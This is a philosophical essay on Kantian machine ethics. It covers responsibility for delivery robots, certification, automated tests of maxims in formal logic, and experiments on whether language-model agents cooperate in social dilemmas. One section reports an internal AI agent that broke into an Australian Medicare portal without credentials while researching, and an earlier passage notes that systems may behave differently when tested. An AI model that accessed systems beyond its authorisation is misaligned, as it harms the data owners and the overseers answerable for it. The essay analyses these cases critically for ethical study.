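In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), Deborah Johnson argues that computers are not moral agents because they lack the mental states that turn behaviour into action. But she also denies that they are neutral. Designers make a system respond to certain inputs in certain ways, so it remains directed at a result even when the designers are absent. She therefore thinks we have to consider the designer, the user and the system together, though only the people can be responsible.

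For a delivery robot, this suggests dividing the duties between designer and owner. The designer decides what the robot can detect and how quickly it can stop, so she has a duty to pedestrians to make it able to give way. The owner decides where it goes, how fast, and how long it runs between repairs. These duties overlap, so if the designer offers an "assertive" setting and the owner uses it, both are responsible for its use.

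In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can fairly blame their makers for behaviour that the makers could neither predict nor control.

In the *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that the bad results of a wrongful action count against the person who did it, while the bad results of an action he was obliged to do do not. A firm that sends out a robot without proper testing has already acted wrongly, so under this rule it must answer for any harm the robot does, whether or not anybody could have predicted it. If the firm did everything it owed to the public and the robot still hurts someone, the firm hasn't wronged that person, though the law may have good reasons to make it pay compensation.

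The rule may be too harsh, because it would hold a firm that skipped a brake test responsible for an injury caused by the steering. We could limit it to the kind of harm the missing precaution was meant to prevent, as courts often do in negligence cases. We would still have to decide how much testing a firm has a duty to do.

### What a certificate can do

Loke's proposal that cities certify robots as cooperative partly answers that. Certification would involve something like a driving test, with simulations and trials covering the robot's core functions in the places where it will operate. This suits a machine that isn't a moral agent, because an examiner can check whether it makes way for a cleaning robot without asking why.

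Passing such a test is weaker evidence than one might expect. A robot that fails to give way at one narrow passage in a hundred still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 test passages without a failure. If a city admits a hundred of these robots and each meets twenty narrow passages a day, between them they will fail to give way about twenty times a day.

A machine may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced the car's pollution only during the test. American courts sent an engineer and a manager to prison because the company's employees had used the software to deceive regulators, although it was natural to say that the cars cheated.

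So a certificate can't replace the firm's own duty. If a firm discovers in March that its robots don't recognise white canes, it can't keep sending them out just because they passed certification in January. The city also takes on a duty, because people will be less careful around robots they believe the city has checked.

### The owner and the person in the lift

A robot may have to choose between doing what its owner wants and making room for a stranger. Loke mentions that the requirements of a machine's stakeholders can conflict with cooperating, and that this makes "cooperate first" hard to adopt. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* gives the example of a delivery robot that needs a lift when someone in a wheelchair is already riding in it. The robot has to decide whether to ask this person to get out.

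If the owner were making the delivery himself, he would not be allowed to drag the person out of the lift, and sending a robot doesn't give him permission to do so. Nor does promising his customer a parcel by noon, because a promise to one person doesn't cancel what he owes to another. But he may sometimes ask the person to get out. Asking seems reasonable if the parcel is insulin, and the person might well agree, but if it is a pair of shoes, he should wait for the lift to come back.

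None of this requires a robot to give way to everybody. A human courier takes his turn at a crossing and is entitled to use the pavement, and a robot that let every pedestrian go first would make few deliveries. The owner's business is a legitimate purpose, and people who share a city have some reason to make room for each other's purposes.

However, a courier who waits loses part of his own day, whereas a robot loses nothing, so any claim the robot has on the lift comes from its owner or the customer. A firm also chooses one policy for all its robots. It may be fair for one courier to ask a wheelchair user for the lift, but a wheelchair user who lives in a busy building might hear the same request from robots twenty times a day.

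Competition makes it harder for firms to be considerate. If a robot loses ten minutes a day by giving way, owners may prefer a model that pushes ahead, and the considerate robot's designer will lose sales. A rule that every robot in the city must give way removes that disadvantage. This is perhaps the best argument for Loke's certificates, because they could help firms that already want to behave well.

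### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent developed by OpenAI broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says that the agent's task was to research medical spending. It was an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI later said that the agent had run commands on the server without an account or password, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patients' records.

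We can judge this conduct without deciding whether the agent has a will. Suppose a human researcher had done the same, on the maxim "To finish my report, I will break into any public website that might have the figures." If every researcher did this, agencies would take such websites offline, and breaking in would no longer produce any figures. The maxim therefore fails Korsgaard's test, and the break-in would also plainly violate what one person owes another. So the agent did something that duty forbids people to do, though it may not have violated a duty itself.

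The Australian government made a similar division in its statements. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a release from the Prime Minister and three ministers about "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites". But the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to the company. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports him as saying that the incident was "completely unacceptable, as I outlined to OpenAI's CEO". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded", which likens the agent to a gun and the company to the person who was careless with it.

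Others named the people they held responsible. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and that OpenAI's officers should answer for what happened. He thought the company could have prevented such attacks simply by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University called the word "misaligned" a bit disingenuous, because developers program these models to overcome obstacles.

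OpenAI said that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". Under Kant's rule about bad results, this isn't a sufficient defence. If it was wrong to let an agent without the usual safeguards act on other people's websites, OpenAI is responsible for what the agent did there, even if it didn't intend it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised both for its models' unauthorised access and for how it handled its response.

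OpenAI's response to the breach is easier to judge than the breach itself, because people were in charge of the response and we can criticise them without a theory of machine agency. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't notify the agency responsible for the portal until 10 September, when it wrote to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of notification inadequate.

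The break-in also bears on whether we should judge machines only by results, though Albanese's reaction to it doesn't settle the question. He called its direct implications minor but still thought it unacceptable, much as we would object to a stranger who searched our desk and took nothing of value. But he added that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious, and a consequentialist could condemn the break-in for that reason. In any case, a minister's reaction couldn't show which theory is right.

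Criminal law has more trouble judging conduct apart from the agent, because many offences require intent or knowledge. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that an AI agent "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all". A prosecutor would have to prove that whoever deployed it had the intent or knowledge, which is very difficult if the agent did something they neither directed nor foresaw. Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the breach.

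The review suggested that officials consider a new offence of "failure to prevent". As Information Age describes it, a company responsible for developing a model that "engages in harmful conduct" would commit the offence if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would have to show what the model did, but not that the model meant to do it. The fault would be the company's failure to take precautions.

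The government says it accepts the review's recommendations, but this one commits it only to considering the offence. As worded, the offence would apply to companies that develop models, not to those that only use them. If a delivery firm bought a well-made model and set its robots to push through crowds, the firm would not be guilty of the offence, even though it would be the one that had wronged the pedestrians.

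## Can a machine apply the universal-law test?

Sanwoolu suggests that a machine with no duties might still check its plans against the universal-law test. The check requires a maxim and a procedure for testing it. Since 2006 researchers have made good progress on the procedure, but they have mostly relied on people to state the maxim.

### Looking for a contradiction

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considers three ways a computer might apply the categorical imperative. The simplest is to check for mere consistency. The computer writes the maxim as a rule for everyone, deduces what follows, and rejects the maxim if it finds a contradiction.

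Few bad maxims contradict themselves. "Every robot refuses to give way" is consistent, and a computer will find no contradiction in it until someone adds the premise that two robots can't fit through a narrow passage at once. *Deontological Machine Ethics* raises a similar worry, that a consistency test may forbid only obviously contradictory maxims.

Another of Powers's versions adds commonsense knowledge. Much of this knowledge has exceptions, so the computer needs non-monotonic reasoning, which lets it withdraw a conclusion when it gets new information. For example, it may conclude that a robot will get through an empty passage, then withdraw this on learning that the passage is flooded. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, explains that Powers finds such premises in Kant. Kant argues that suicide from self-love is wrong because the purpose of self-love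 is to further life, but even he might allow a man to give up his life to save people he loves.

Powers's remaining version treats moral thinking as keeping a set of commitments coherent. The computer compares a new maxim with those it already holds and revises the set if they clash, much as people revise their beliefs when they learn something surprising. A robot with a policy of letting wheelchairs through first can't consistently add a policy of never giving way. But coherence alone doesn't determine which policy the robot should drop, and a robot that started with selfish policies could keep adding others that fit them.

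Powers described all this only in outline. According to the survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), nobody had proposed an implementation of any of the three versions.

### Reasons that anyone could have

Hooker and Kim (2018) made the test more exact in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* and developed it further with Thomas Donaldson. They start from the idea that the force of a reason doesn't depend on who has it. As *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) explains, someone who thinks certain reasons justify an act must think those reasons justify it for anyone they apply to.

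They call a set of reasons together with an act an action plan. In their example, a shopper would like a new watch and can get away with stealing one, so he steals one. If C stands for the reasons and A for the act, the generalisation principle for an agent a is

◇ₐ P[∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)]

In words, the agent a can rationally believe (◇ₐ) that it is possible (P) for everyone to take C as a reason to do A while the reasons still hold for a and a does A. The thief can't rationally believe this, because if everyone who could get away with stealing a watch did so, shops would lock up their watches and he could no longer get away with it.

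This version may not need the non-monotonic reasoning that Powers discussed. Hooker (2024), in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, points out that the principle assesses an act together with its rationale, so the rationale can already include what looks like an exception. Driving through a red light to get a dying man to hospital is a different action plan from driving through it to catch a film.

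One of McDonald's objections is that the machine would have to judge what it is rational to believe and imagine a world in which everyone has the same plan. In 2022 he thought this went far beyond what neural networks could do. The objection is much weaker now, since a current language model can easily describe what shops would do if everyone shoplifted.

A more lasting objection is that the principle detects only contradictions in conception. A firm that plans never to help anyone can rationally believe that everyone might do the same. Its maxim fails Kant's test only because the firm cannot rationally will that everyone adopt it, and the formula has no symbol for willing.

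Hooker and Kim add a principle of autonomy, under which an agent's plans must not interfere with other agents' plans. McDonald thinks this is too strict. If two party guests both plan to take the last piece of brie, the one who gets there first does nothing wrong. Hooker and Kim could perhaps answer that the slower guest's real plan was to take the brie if it was still there, and nobody has interfered with that plan.

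They add a utilitarian principle, that an act must produce at least as much good as any alternative the other principles allow. McDonald argues that a machine could satisfy all three principles and still act wrongly. In his example, everyone drives an automated car and has agreed that, when a crash seems inevitable, a car may veer into pedestrians if they are fewer than its passengers. He thinks a car that did this would use the pedestrians merely as means. This is debatable because the agreement may lower everyone's risk of death, as the shoving robot did for the six workers in the loading bay. If he is right, the machine also needs the formula of humanity, and he doubts that a neural network could distinguish using someone from using someone *merely* as a means.

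### People as means

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) present software for their own version of that formulation. The software works from a causal model that lists the possible acts, their consequences, the agent's goals, and the people each act or consequence helps or harms.

An act treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits her and none harms her. It treats her as a means if it affects her in a way that is necessary for reaching a goal. The software permits an act only if everyone the act treats as a means is also treated as an end.

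Suppose a delivery robot drives straight at a pedestrian, who steps aside into the road, so the robot gets through sooner. The robot needed her to move, so it has used her as a means. The software forbids this because an earlier delivery does nothing for her. If the robot also splashes a man as it crosses a puddle, the software doesn't count him as a means, because wetting his trousers doesn't help the robot arrive. Lindner and Bentzen offer a stricter reading, in which everyone affected by an act's direct consequences counts as a means, including the man who was splashed.

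But suppose the woman in the road is also the customer. The earlier delivery benefits her, and none of the robot's goals harms her, so the software allows the robot to drive her into traffic to bring her parcel sooner. Its rule works better for one of Lindner and Bentzen's own cases, in which a man has his leg amputated to save his life. Both acts hurt someone for that person's own benefit. They differ morally because only the man consented, and the model doesn't represent consent.

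### Proving that a maxim fails

Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) returns to the universal-law test, using Isabelle, a program that finds and checks proofs. A maxim in this system consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. Singh adds Korsgaard's test for a practical contradiction to an existing logic of obligation as an axiom.

Isabelle also needs some facts. Singh defines a liar's goal as one that requires someone to believe him, and assumes that nobody believes a statement if everyone lies about it. From these, Isabelle proves that lying is prohibited. It also proves that joking is permissible, because a joke may be just as false as a lie, but its goal is to amuse and doesn't require anyone to believe it. With a few more assumptions, Isabelle proves that you may lie to a murderer who hides his intentions and asks where his victim is.

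Singh also found that the circumstances of a maxim must not already contain its act or goal, a condition the philosophical literature doesn't discuss. The maxim "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast" violates this condition, and the axiom becomes inconsistent if it covers such maxims.

Singh's definition of an effective maxim seems too strict, however. It requires that a person achieve the goal if he wills the maxim and not achieve it otherwise. Taken literally, this means swimming isn't an effective way for someone to get fit if he could also get fit by running.

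In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) avoids this problem by spelling out what a rational agent is committed to instead of defining effectiveness. The system, called the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, has four main expressions.

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Does(a, b) | Agent a does act b |
| Causes(X, Y) | Doing or omitting an act, X, brings about Y |
| Wills(a, Y) | Agent a wills that Y be true |
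| For(X, Y) | The maxim "I will do X to achieve Y" |

In this logic, anyone who wills something also wills whatever follows from it and doesn't will its opposite. Anyone who acts on a maxim takes the act to be a cause of the maxim's purpose. Anyone who wills anything must be alive.

In Olson's main example, Karli falsely promises to repay Jan in order to get money for travel. In the logic, replacing the names in her maxim with variables universalises it, giving the law that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The next step is to suppose that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible; otherwise it is permissible.

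Olson proves that three maxims fail: making the false promise, murdering a rival candidate to get a job, and never helping anyone in order to have more leisure. With the promise and the murder, the agent, Karli, wills both that her act achieves her purpose and that it doesn't. With leisure, she wills a world in which nobody helps her. One of Olson's premises is that nobody can live without some help, so she wills that she is not alive, but she must be alive to will anything. This is a contradiction in the will, which McDonald found missing from Hooker and Kim's principle.

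The logic evaluates each act together with its purpose, so it can forbid cutting Jan with a knife to get a job but permit a surgeon to cut her, with her consent, to save her life. A machine with a simple rule against harming people would forbid the surgery too, unless someone had added an exception.

Some details of Olson's logic still need work. One of its premises is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody breaks them, so a single false promise anywhere would end lending. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional lies, and says that the logic will need to express "few" and "most". The logic also yields the odd conclusion that Karli must help somebody *in order to have leisure time*, because it derives the obligation by reversing the act and keeping the purpose. Kant's duty of aid requires her to care about other people's ends, regardless of how this affects her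 leisure.

### One robot, three descriptions

Suppose a firm programs its delivery robots never to give way, so that they arrive sooner. Each robot meets ten others on a trip. When robots take turns, each gives way five times and loses 20 seconds each time, so a robot that never gives way saves 100 seconds. When two robots meet and neither gives way, they block the passage for two minutes until somebody moves them. If no robot ever gave way, each would lose 20 minutes a trip.

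We can write the firm's maxim in Olson's logic, treating what the robots do as the firm's own act:

For(∀r ¬Does(firm, give way to r), the firm's robots arrive sooner)

The logic needs two facts about the world. One is that other firms also want their robots to arrive sooner. The other is that refusing to give way makes a robot arrive sooner only if the robots it meets don't refuse as well. The proof then goes like this:

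1. The universal law is that every firm that wants its robots to arrive sooner never gives way.
2. Other firms want this, so under the law their robots never give way.
3. The firm's refusal therefore doesn't make its robots arrive sooner. Since the firm wills the law, it wills this consequence too.
4. In acting on its maxim, the firm also wills that its refusal does make its robots arrive sooner.
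5. The firm wills something and its opposite, so the maxim is impermissible.

But the firm could say just as truthfully that its robots follow their planned routes to arrive sooner. Every firm could do that, and neither of the facts we supplied links following a route to getting stuck. This maxim therefore produces no contradiction and is permissible.

The firm could also add detail to the maxim, for example by having its robots refuse to give way only when they are running late on a Tuesday with a parcel due by six. Suppose one robot in 200 is in this position. Even if every such robot refuses, it rarely meets another, and on average it loses only 6 seconds a trip to blockages. It still saves 94 seconds, so this maxim is permissible too.

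| What the firm says its robots do | What happens if every firm does it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Follow their planned routes | Nothing in the stated facts delays them | Permissible |
| Never give way | They lose 20 minutes a trip | Impermissible |
| Refuse to give way when late on a Tuesday with a parcel due by six | They save 94 seconds a trip | Permissible |

All three descriptions may be true of the same robot forcing the same pram into the road. The logic is correct in each case, but it doesn't determine which description to use, so someone must choose one before the test can run.

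Olson recognises this problem, noting that the logic might permit Karli's murder of her rival if we described it as "destroying a collection of cells". Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to stop people from tailoring a maxim to pass the test, but the Tuesday example shows that they can put the same detail into the description of the act. Replacing names with variables stops a firm from exempting itself by name, but the firm can still use a description that happens to fit few robots besides its own.

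### Which description is the right one?

Hooker and Kim propose that an action plan must be as general as possible while still describing the agent's actual reasons. Their example is an ambulance driver who puts on his siren because the traffic is heavy and he is late for an appointment with his boss. Those exact circumstances are rare, so he could still get away with it if all ambulance drivers did the same in them. But if he would also use the siren when late to pick up his children, then the boss and the traffic aren't essential to his reasons, and his real plan is to use the siren whenever it's important to be on time. If every driver did that, the city would crack down, so the plan fails the test.

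We can treat the robots the same way. If they would also push through when late on a Wednesday, Tuesday isn't one of the reasons and we should leave it out. This is easier to check for a machine than for a person, because we can run the robot's program on a simulated Wednesday, whereas the driver may not know what he would do.

But the firm may really have programmed its robots to push through only on Tuesdays. We then have to ask why it chose Tuesdays, which we can't learn from the program. This fits Hooker and Kim's approach, since they regard the programmer as the agent whose reasons count. However, their rule covers how to describe the reasons for an act, not whether to describe the act itself as following a route or as never giving way.

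Adding detail to a maxim can be legitimate. Sanwoolu discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who argues that the categorical imperative can't tell us how to form maxims. Causing someone pain is normally wrong. It may not be wrong if the pain is a lawful punishment, but it is wrong if the court convicted an innocent person. Each of these details should change our verdict, unlike an irrelevant detail such as the day of the week.

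Singh gives the example of a man who reasons, "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." So few people have this name that everyone could follow the maxim and the lies would still work. To exclude this maxim, we have to say that a person's name is morally irrelevant here, and Singh's system has no definition of moral relevance. Singh also considers a man who wants to marry another man. Some critics of Kant object that if all men married men, nobody would have children. Kantians often reply that his maxim is to marry the person he loves, and everyone can act on that. To describe his maxim correctly, we need to know that people generally marry for love.

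So we need to know quite a lot about what matters morally before we can use the test, although we wanted the test largely to tell us that. It can still be useful when, for example, a firm has described its policy as never giving way. The proof then shows that the policy works only because other firms don't share it, which the firm may not have noticed. But programmers can't avoid moral judgement by giving a robot only logic and facts. Hooker and Kim leave it to people to identify the action plan, and Singh calls translating real situations into maxims an open problem. Olson says that the new logic reduces the need for human moral intuition but may not remove it.

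### Can a language model choose the description?

Sanwoolu thinks that transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, might be able to form maxims. On the reading of Kant that she favours, people form maxims by practical judgment, which relates particular cases to general rules. They may revise a rule when a case turns out to have an important feature, such as a promise made under duress. She doesn't think machines have practical judgment, but she argues that transformers have a functional equivalent.

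Sanwoolu's argument is about self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs each word in a text against the others. This lets the transformer distinguish the meaning of "lies" in "Speak no lies" from its meaning in "He lies down", much as a person places each sentence under the right concept. She infers that a transformer could also place an act under the right maxim.

Going from identifying a word's meaning to judging what matters morally is a large step. The word "lies" normally has one correct reading in each sentence, and the neighbouring words settle it. But "follows its route" and "never gives way" are both correct descriptions of the robot, and the question is which one matters morally. A transformer may be able to answer that, but we can't tell from the mechanism alone, because transformers that reason badly have it too.

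Sanwoolu also gives an example. She told Google's Gemini model that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it to state his maxim and test it as a Kantian would. Gemini suggested that Harry's maxim was to use the oven even though it wastes energy, and said that this could not be a universal law. When she asked for other possible maxims, it offered three:

- using whatever appliances are available, regardless of their efficiency, which it said would probably fail
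- using this oven because he can't afford a better one, which it said might pass or fail
- using it this once while working towards a more sustainable solution, which it said would more likely pass

Sanwoolu sees some sensitivity to context in the exchange, especially in the mention of what Harry can afford. But the exchange also illustrates the problem with the robots. The verdict changed from fail to probable pass although Harry's act stayed the same, and nothing in the story showed which maxim was his. Gemini didn't ask why he used that oven, though it could have.

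Sanwoolu calls the model's sensitivity in the example a simulation. She notes that the model rejected maxims because of bad results, such as the depletion of resources, whereas a Kantian would look for a contradiction in the will. She proposes training future systems on examples of how a Kantian agent forms and tests maxims. But whoever prepared those examples would have to choose the descriptions, so the system would learn their moral judgement along with the test.

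### How well do current models do?

*MoReBench* (2025) includes a test of whether language models can reason within a given moral theory. Experts in moral philosophy wrote detailed marking criteria for 150 scenarios, thirty for each of five theories. Models from 2025 earned an average of 65.9 per cent of the available marks for Kantian reasoning, about the same as for utilitarian reasoning and more than for virtue ethics. In a larger set of scenarios with no assigned theory, they met fewer than half of the criteria for weighing conflicting considerations. These marks may be better than they look, because moral philosophers averaged only about 0.54 out of 1 when they wrote their own best answers to some of the scenarios.

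These results suggest that models can produce much of what an expert expects from a Kantian discussion. They don't show whether a model would choose the same maxim if someone described the same act differently.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, came closer to that question. They asked eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then repeated the cases with distractions, such as an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else, and scored how similar the lists were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score.

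For each model, the lists for the plain and cluttered versions had an average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, so the models were responding to the same moral content despite the clutter. But the number of features they listed often changed, and the researchers can't rule out that some of these changes mattered morally. In several conditions, a much smaller language model scored about as low as if the cases had been unrelated, which is further reason to doubt that self-attention is enough by itself.

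A model that reliably ignored irrelevant details would be harder to fool with a maxim about Tuesdays. But Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time. They also kept the original act and added irrelevant details, whereas a firm that says its robot "follows its planned route" leaves out the feature that matters. A more direct test would give a model each of the three descriptions of the robot in a separate conversation, then show it a video of the robot and the pram and ask it to state the maxim itself.

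## Do AI agents given Kantian rules cooperate?

A model that could state the right maxim for a robot might still not act on it. Several research groups have tested how language models act in games where the experimenters decide in advance which option counts as cooperating, so nobody has to choose a maxim. Some groups put a Kantian rule in the model's instructions. Others trained the model to follow one, using worked examples or deducting points whenever it broke the rule.

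### Five fishers and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of a language model share a simulated lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever the copies leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. Each month the copies privately choose their catches, then see what the others took and discuss it. If each takes 10 tons a month, they can fish forever. If each takes 12, 40 tons remain after the first catch and grow to 80, and the lake is empty in the third month.

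The researchers tested fifteen models on the lake and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53 per cent of runs. Several smaller ones used it up in the first month every time.

Piatti and colleagues then added a statement to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, the resource lasted four months longer. They call this method universalization, after the question "What if everybody does that?", which is close to Loke's K-question.

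However, the sentence also gave the agents the limit, which most models were bad at working out. Without group discussion, a model chose a sustainable catch at most 30 per cent of the time. The researchers compared the sentence with no sentence at all, so we can't tell whether the agents benefited from thinking about everyone doing the same or just from having the number. The number would have been useful to a selfish fisher too, because catching 10 tons a month for a year brings in 120 tons, while emptying the lake at once brings each fisher 20.

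Later results fit the simpler explanation. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the lake experiment and added newer models. They found that large models could sustain the lake with or without the sentence, while small ones failed without it. We would expect this if the sentence supplied foresight that the large models already had. In mixed groups, strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 could also lead weaker ones to behave more like them.

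DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, and the models of late 2026 can presumably halve 100 without difficulty. But an agent that can work out the limit may still exceed it to gain more. In another of Piatti and colleagues' experiments, a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The others sometimes persuaded it to take less, but the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

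### When the decent choice costs something

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) made the conflict between morality and profit explicit. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, each of two firms can train its AI model on data that violates users' privacy. If there are 100 new users in a month, two firms that respect privacy get 50 each. A firm that violates it alone gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both violate it, watchdogs notice and the firms get 30 each.

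The other moral settings were a contract between business partners to report their earnings truthfully, and a choice between a cheap, polluting household cleaner and a safe one. Each setting also had a public goods version, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund. Opponents either always cooperated or always defected. The researchers gave the agents no explicit goal or moral rule, and ran the same games in neutral language for comparison.

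| Model | Cooperation, neutral game | Cooperation, moral setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 8% |

Every model cooperated more in the moral settings, but none did so consistently. A score of 100 per cent isn't necessarily desirable, because the scoring treats cooperation with a constant defector as the moral choice. An agent might reasonably stop reporting its earnings to a partner who never reports his. An agent that did this but never harmed users or the environment would score about 83 per cent, and most of the models scored far below that.

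Every model cooperated less when a low payoff could put it out of the game, and less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the opponent's behaviour had the largest effect. Rewording the instructions made a difference of only about 2 percentage points on average in the two models that Backmann and colleagues checked.

Most models behaved best under the contract and worst with users' privacy. A Kantian can explain why the contract mattered, since a promise creates a perfect duty. But a firm that exploits people's data without their agreement also seems to wrong them, by treating them merely as means, so a Kantian agent has no obvious reason to behave worse there. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models treated a business partner better than a competitor. If so, users were treated worse because the two firms were competitors, which had nothing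 to do with the users.

### A penalty for betraying a cooperator

Describing a situation in moral terms therefore isn't enough to make a model reliable. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) instead trained Gemma 2, a small model with about two billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The researchers called the options "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't rely on what it had already learned about the game. In the main experiments, its opponent played tit for tat.

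One version of the model received a duty-based reward. It lost 3 points if it defected against an opponent who had cooperated on the previous turn, and otherwise its reward was zero. Another version received a utilitarian reward equal to the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating always raises that sum by 2 points, from 4 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 4 against a defector.

Both the duty-trained model and the utilitarian model learned to cooperate with an opponent playing tit for tat. Against an opponent that moved at random, the duty-trained model almost never defected after the opponent had cooperated, but mostly defected after the opponent had defected. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly always, even when the opponent had just exploited it.

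Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four other games, including the stag hunt, with the actions renamed. The duty-trained model followed its norm in all of them. The utilitarian model also kept cooperating, even in a game where both players do best if both "defect". Its training had rewarded total welfare, but it seems to have learned something closer to the rule "Cooperate". Loke's default rule has the same fault when the joint stag is worth less than two hares.

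The duty-based reward is also more practical, because an agent needs to remember only the other side's last move to follow the norm, whereas it has to know what everyone else gets to maximise total welfare. A delivery robot can see that another robot has just given way, but it can hardly know what the delay cost the other firm.

However, the model learned a narrower lesson than these results suggest. Its behaviour changed when the researchers kept the original action names but swapped their meanings, because it had tied its strategy partly to the names. The transfer tests used new names, "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting, but these still gave cooperation the lower number.

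It is also debatable how Kantian the norm is. Tennant and colleagues cite Kant, but as White pointed out, the universal-law test doesn't condemn every maxim of defecting against a cooperator. The norm is closer to fair play, which forbids exploiting others' restraint.

And even a perfect record under this norm wouldn't show that the model cooperated from duty. It learned to avoid a penalty, much as Kant's shopkeeper avoids losing customers. Nor does the success of the training show that the norm is right. When the researchers rewarded the model only for its own payoff, it learned to defect. The method can teach either policy, so we need some other reason to prefer one. (They could also partly reverse the selfish training by switching to a moral reward halfway through.)

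Training can also change a model's answers to moral questions. In *MoralReason* (2025), duty-based training raised a model's score for agreement with duty-based ethics on unfamiliar dilemmas from about 0.21 to 0.66. But choosing the dutiful answer to a dilemma doesn't reduce a model's payoff, whereas cooperating in these games often does.

### Teaching the formula

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on the *homo moralis* formula. They set k, the weight the formula gives to what would happen if both players acted alike, to one half.

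For training data, they generated 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. In these games, one player moves and the other sees that move before choosing. They calculated the best choice under the formula and wrote out the reasoning as a worked answer. They assumed that the other player cooperates as often as people did in an earlier experiment. They trained another copy of GPT-4o on 400 answers that maximised only the player's own payoff.

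The table gives average rates of cooperation over six versions of the game, with the results for people from the earlier experiment.

| | Moving first | After the other cooperates | After the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o without this training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o trained to be selfish | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o trained as *homo moralis* | 98% | 89% | 6% |

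The Kantian training didn't make GPT-4o more cooperative, because it already cooperated almost whenever it could. (The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly cooperated at all.) Instructions had little effect on GPT-4o either. It cooperated a lot whether Lu and colleagues told it to balance self-interest against Kantian universalizability or to be purely self-interested.

The training made the model more responsive to the payoffs. In one version of the game, each player gets 45 if both cooperate and 15 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 10. Suppose everyone cooperates when moving first and defects when moving second. A player equally likely to have either role then averages 50, which is better than the 45 from mutual cooperation. Under the formula, the second player should therefore defect after the first has cooperated. In that position, the trained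 model cooperated only 32 per cent of the time.

But it had learned the formula only roughly. In another version, mutual cooperation pays 55 each and mutual defection 20 each. Under the formula, the second player should still defect, because the chance of getting 90 slightly outweighs the formula's moral part, yet the model always cooperated.

The *homo moralis* model did worse in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the split, each gets 10. Lu and colleagues say that a Kantian of this kind would accept any offer, since even 15 is more than 10. The model accepted an offer of 15 only 2 per cent of the time, and the selfish model never did. GPT-4o without the training accepted it 54 per cent of the time. Neither trained model had learned its formula well enough to apply it in a different kind of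 game.

### Cars and prices

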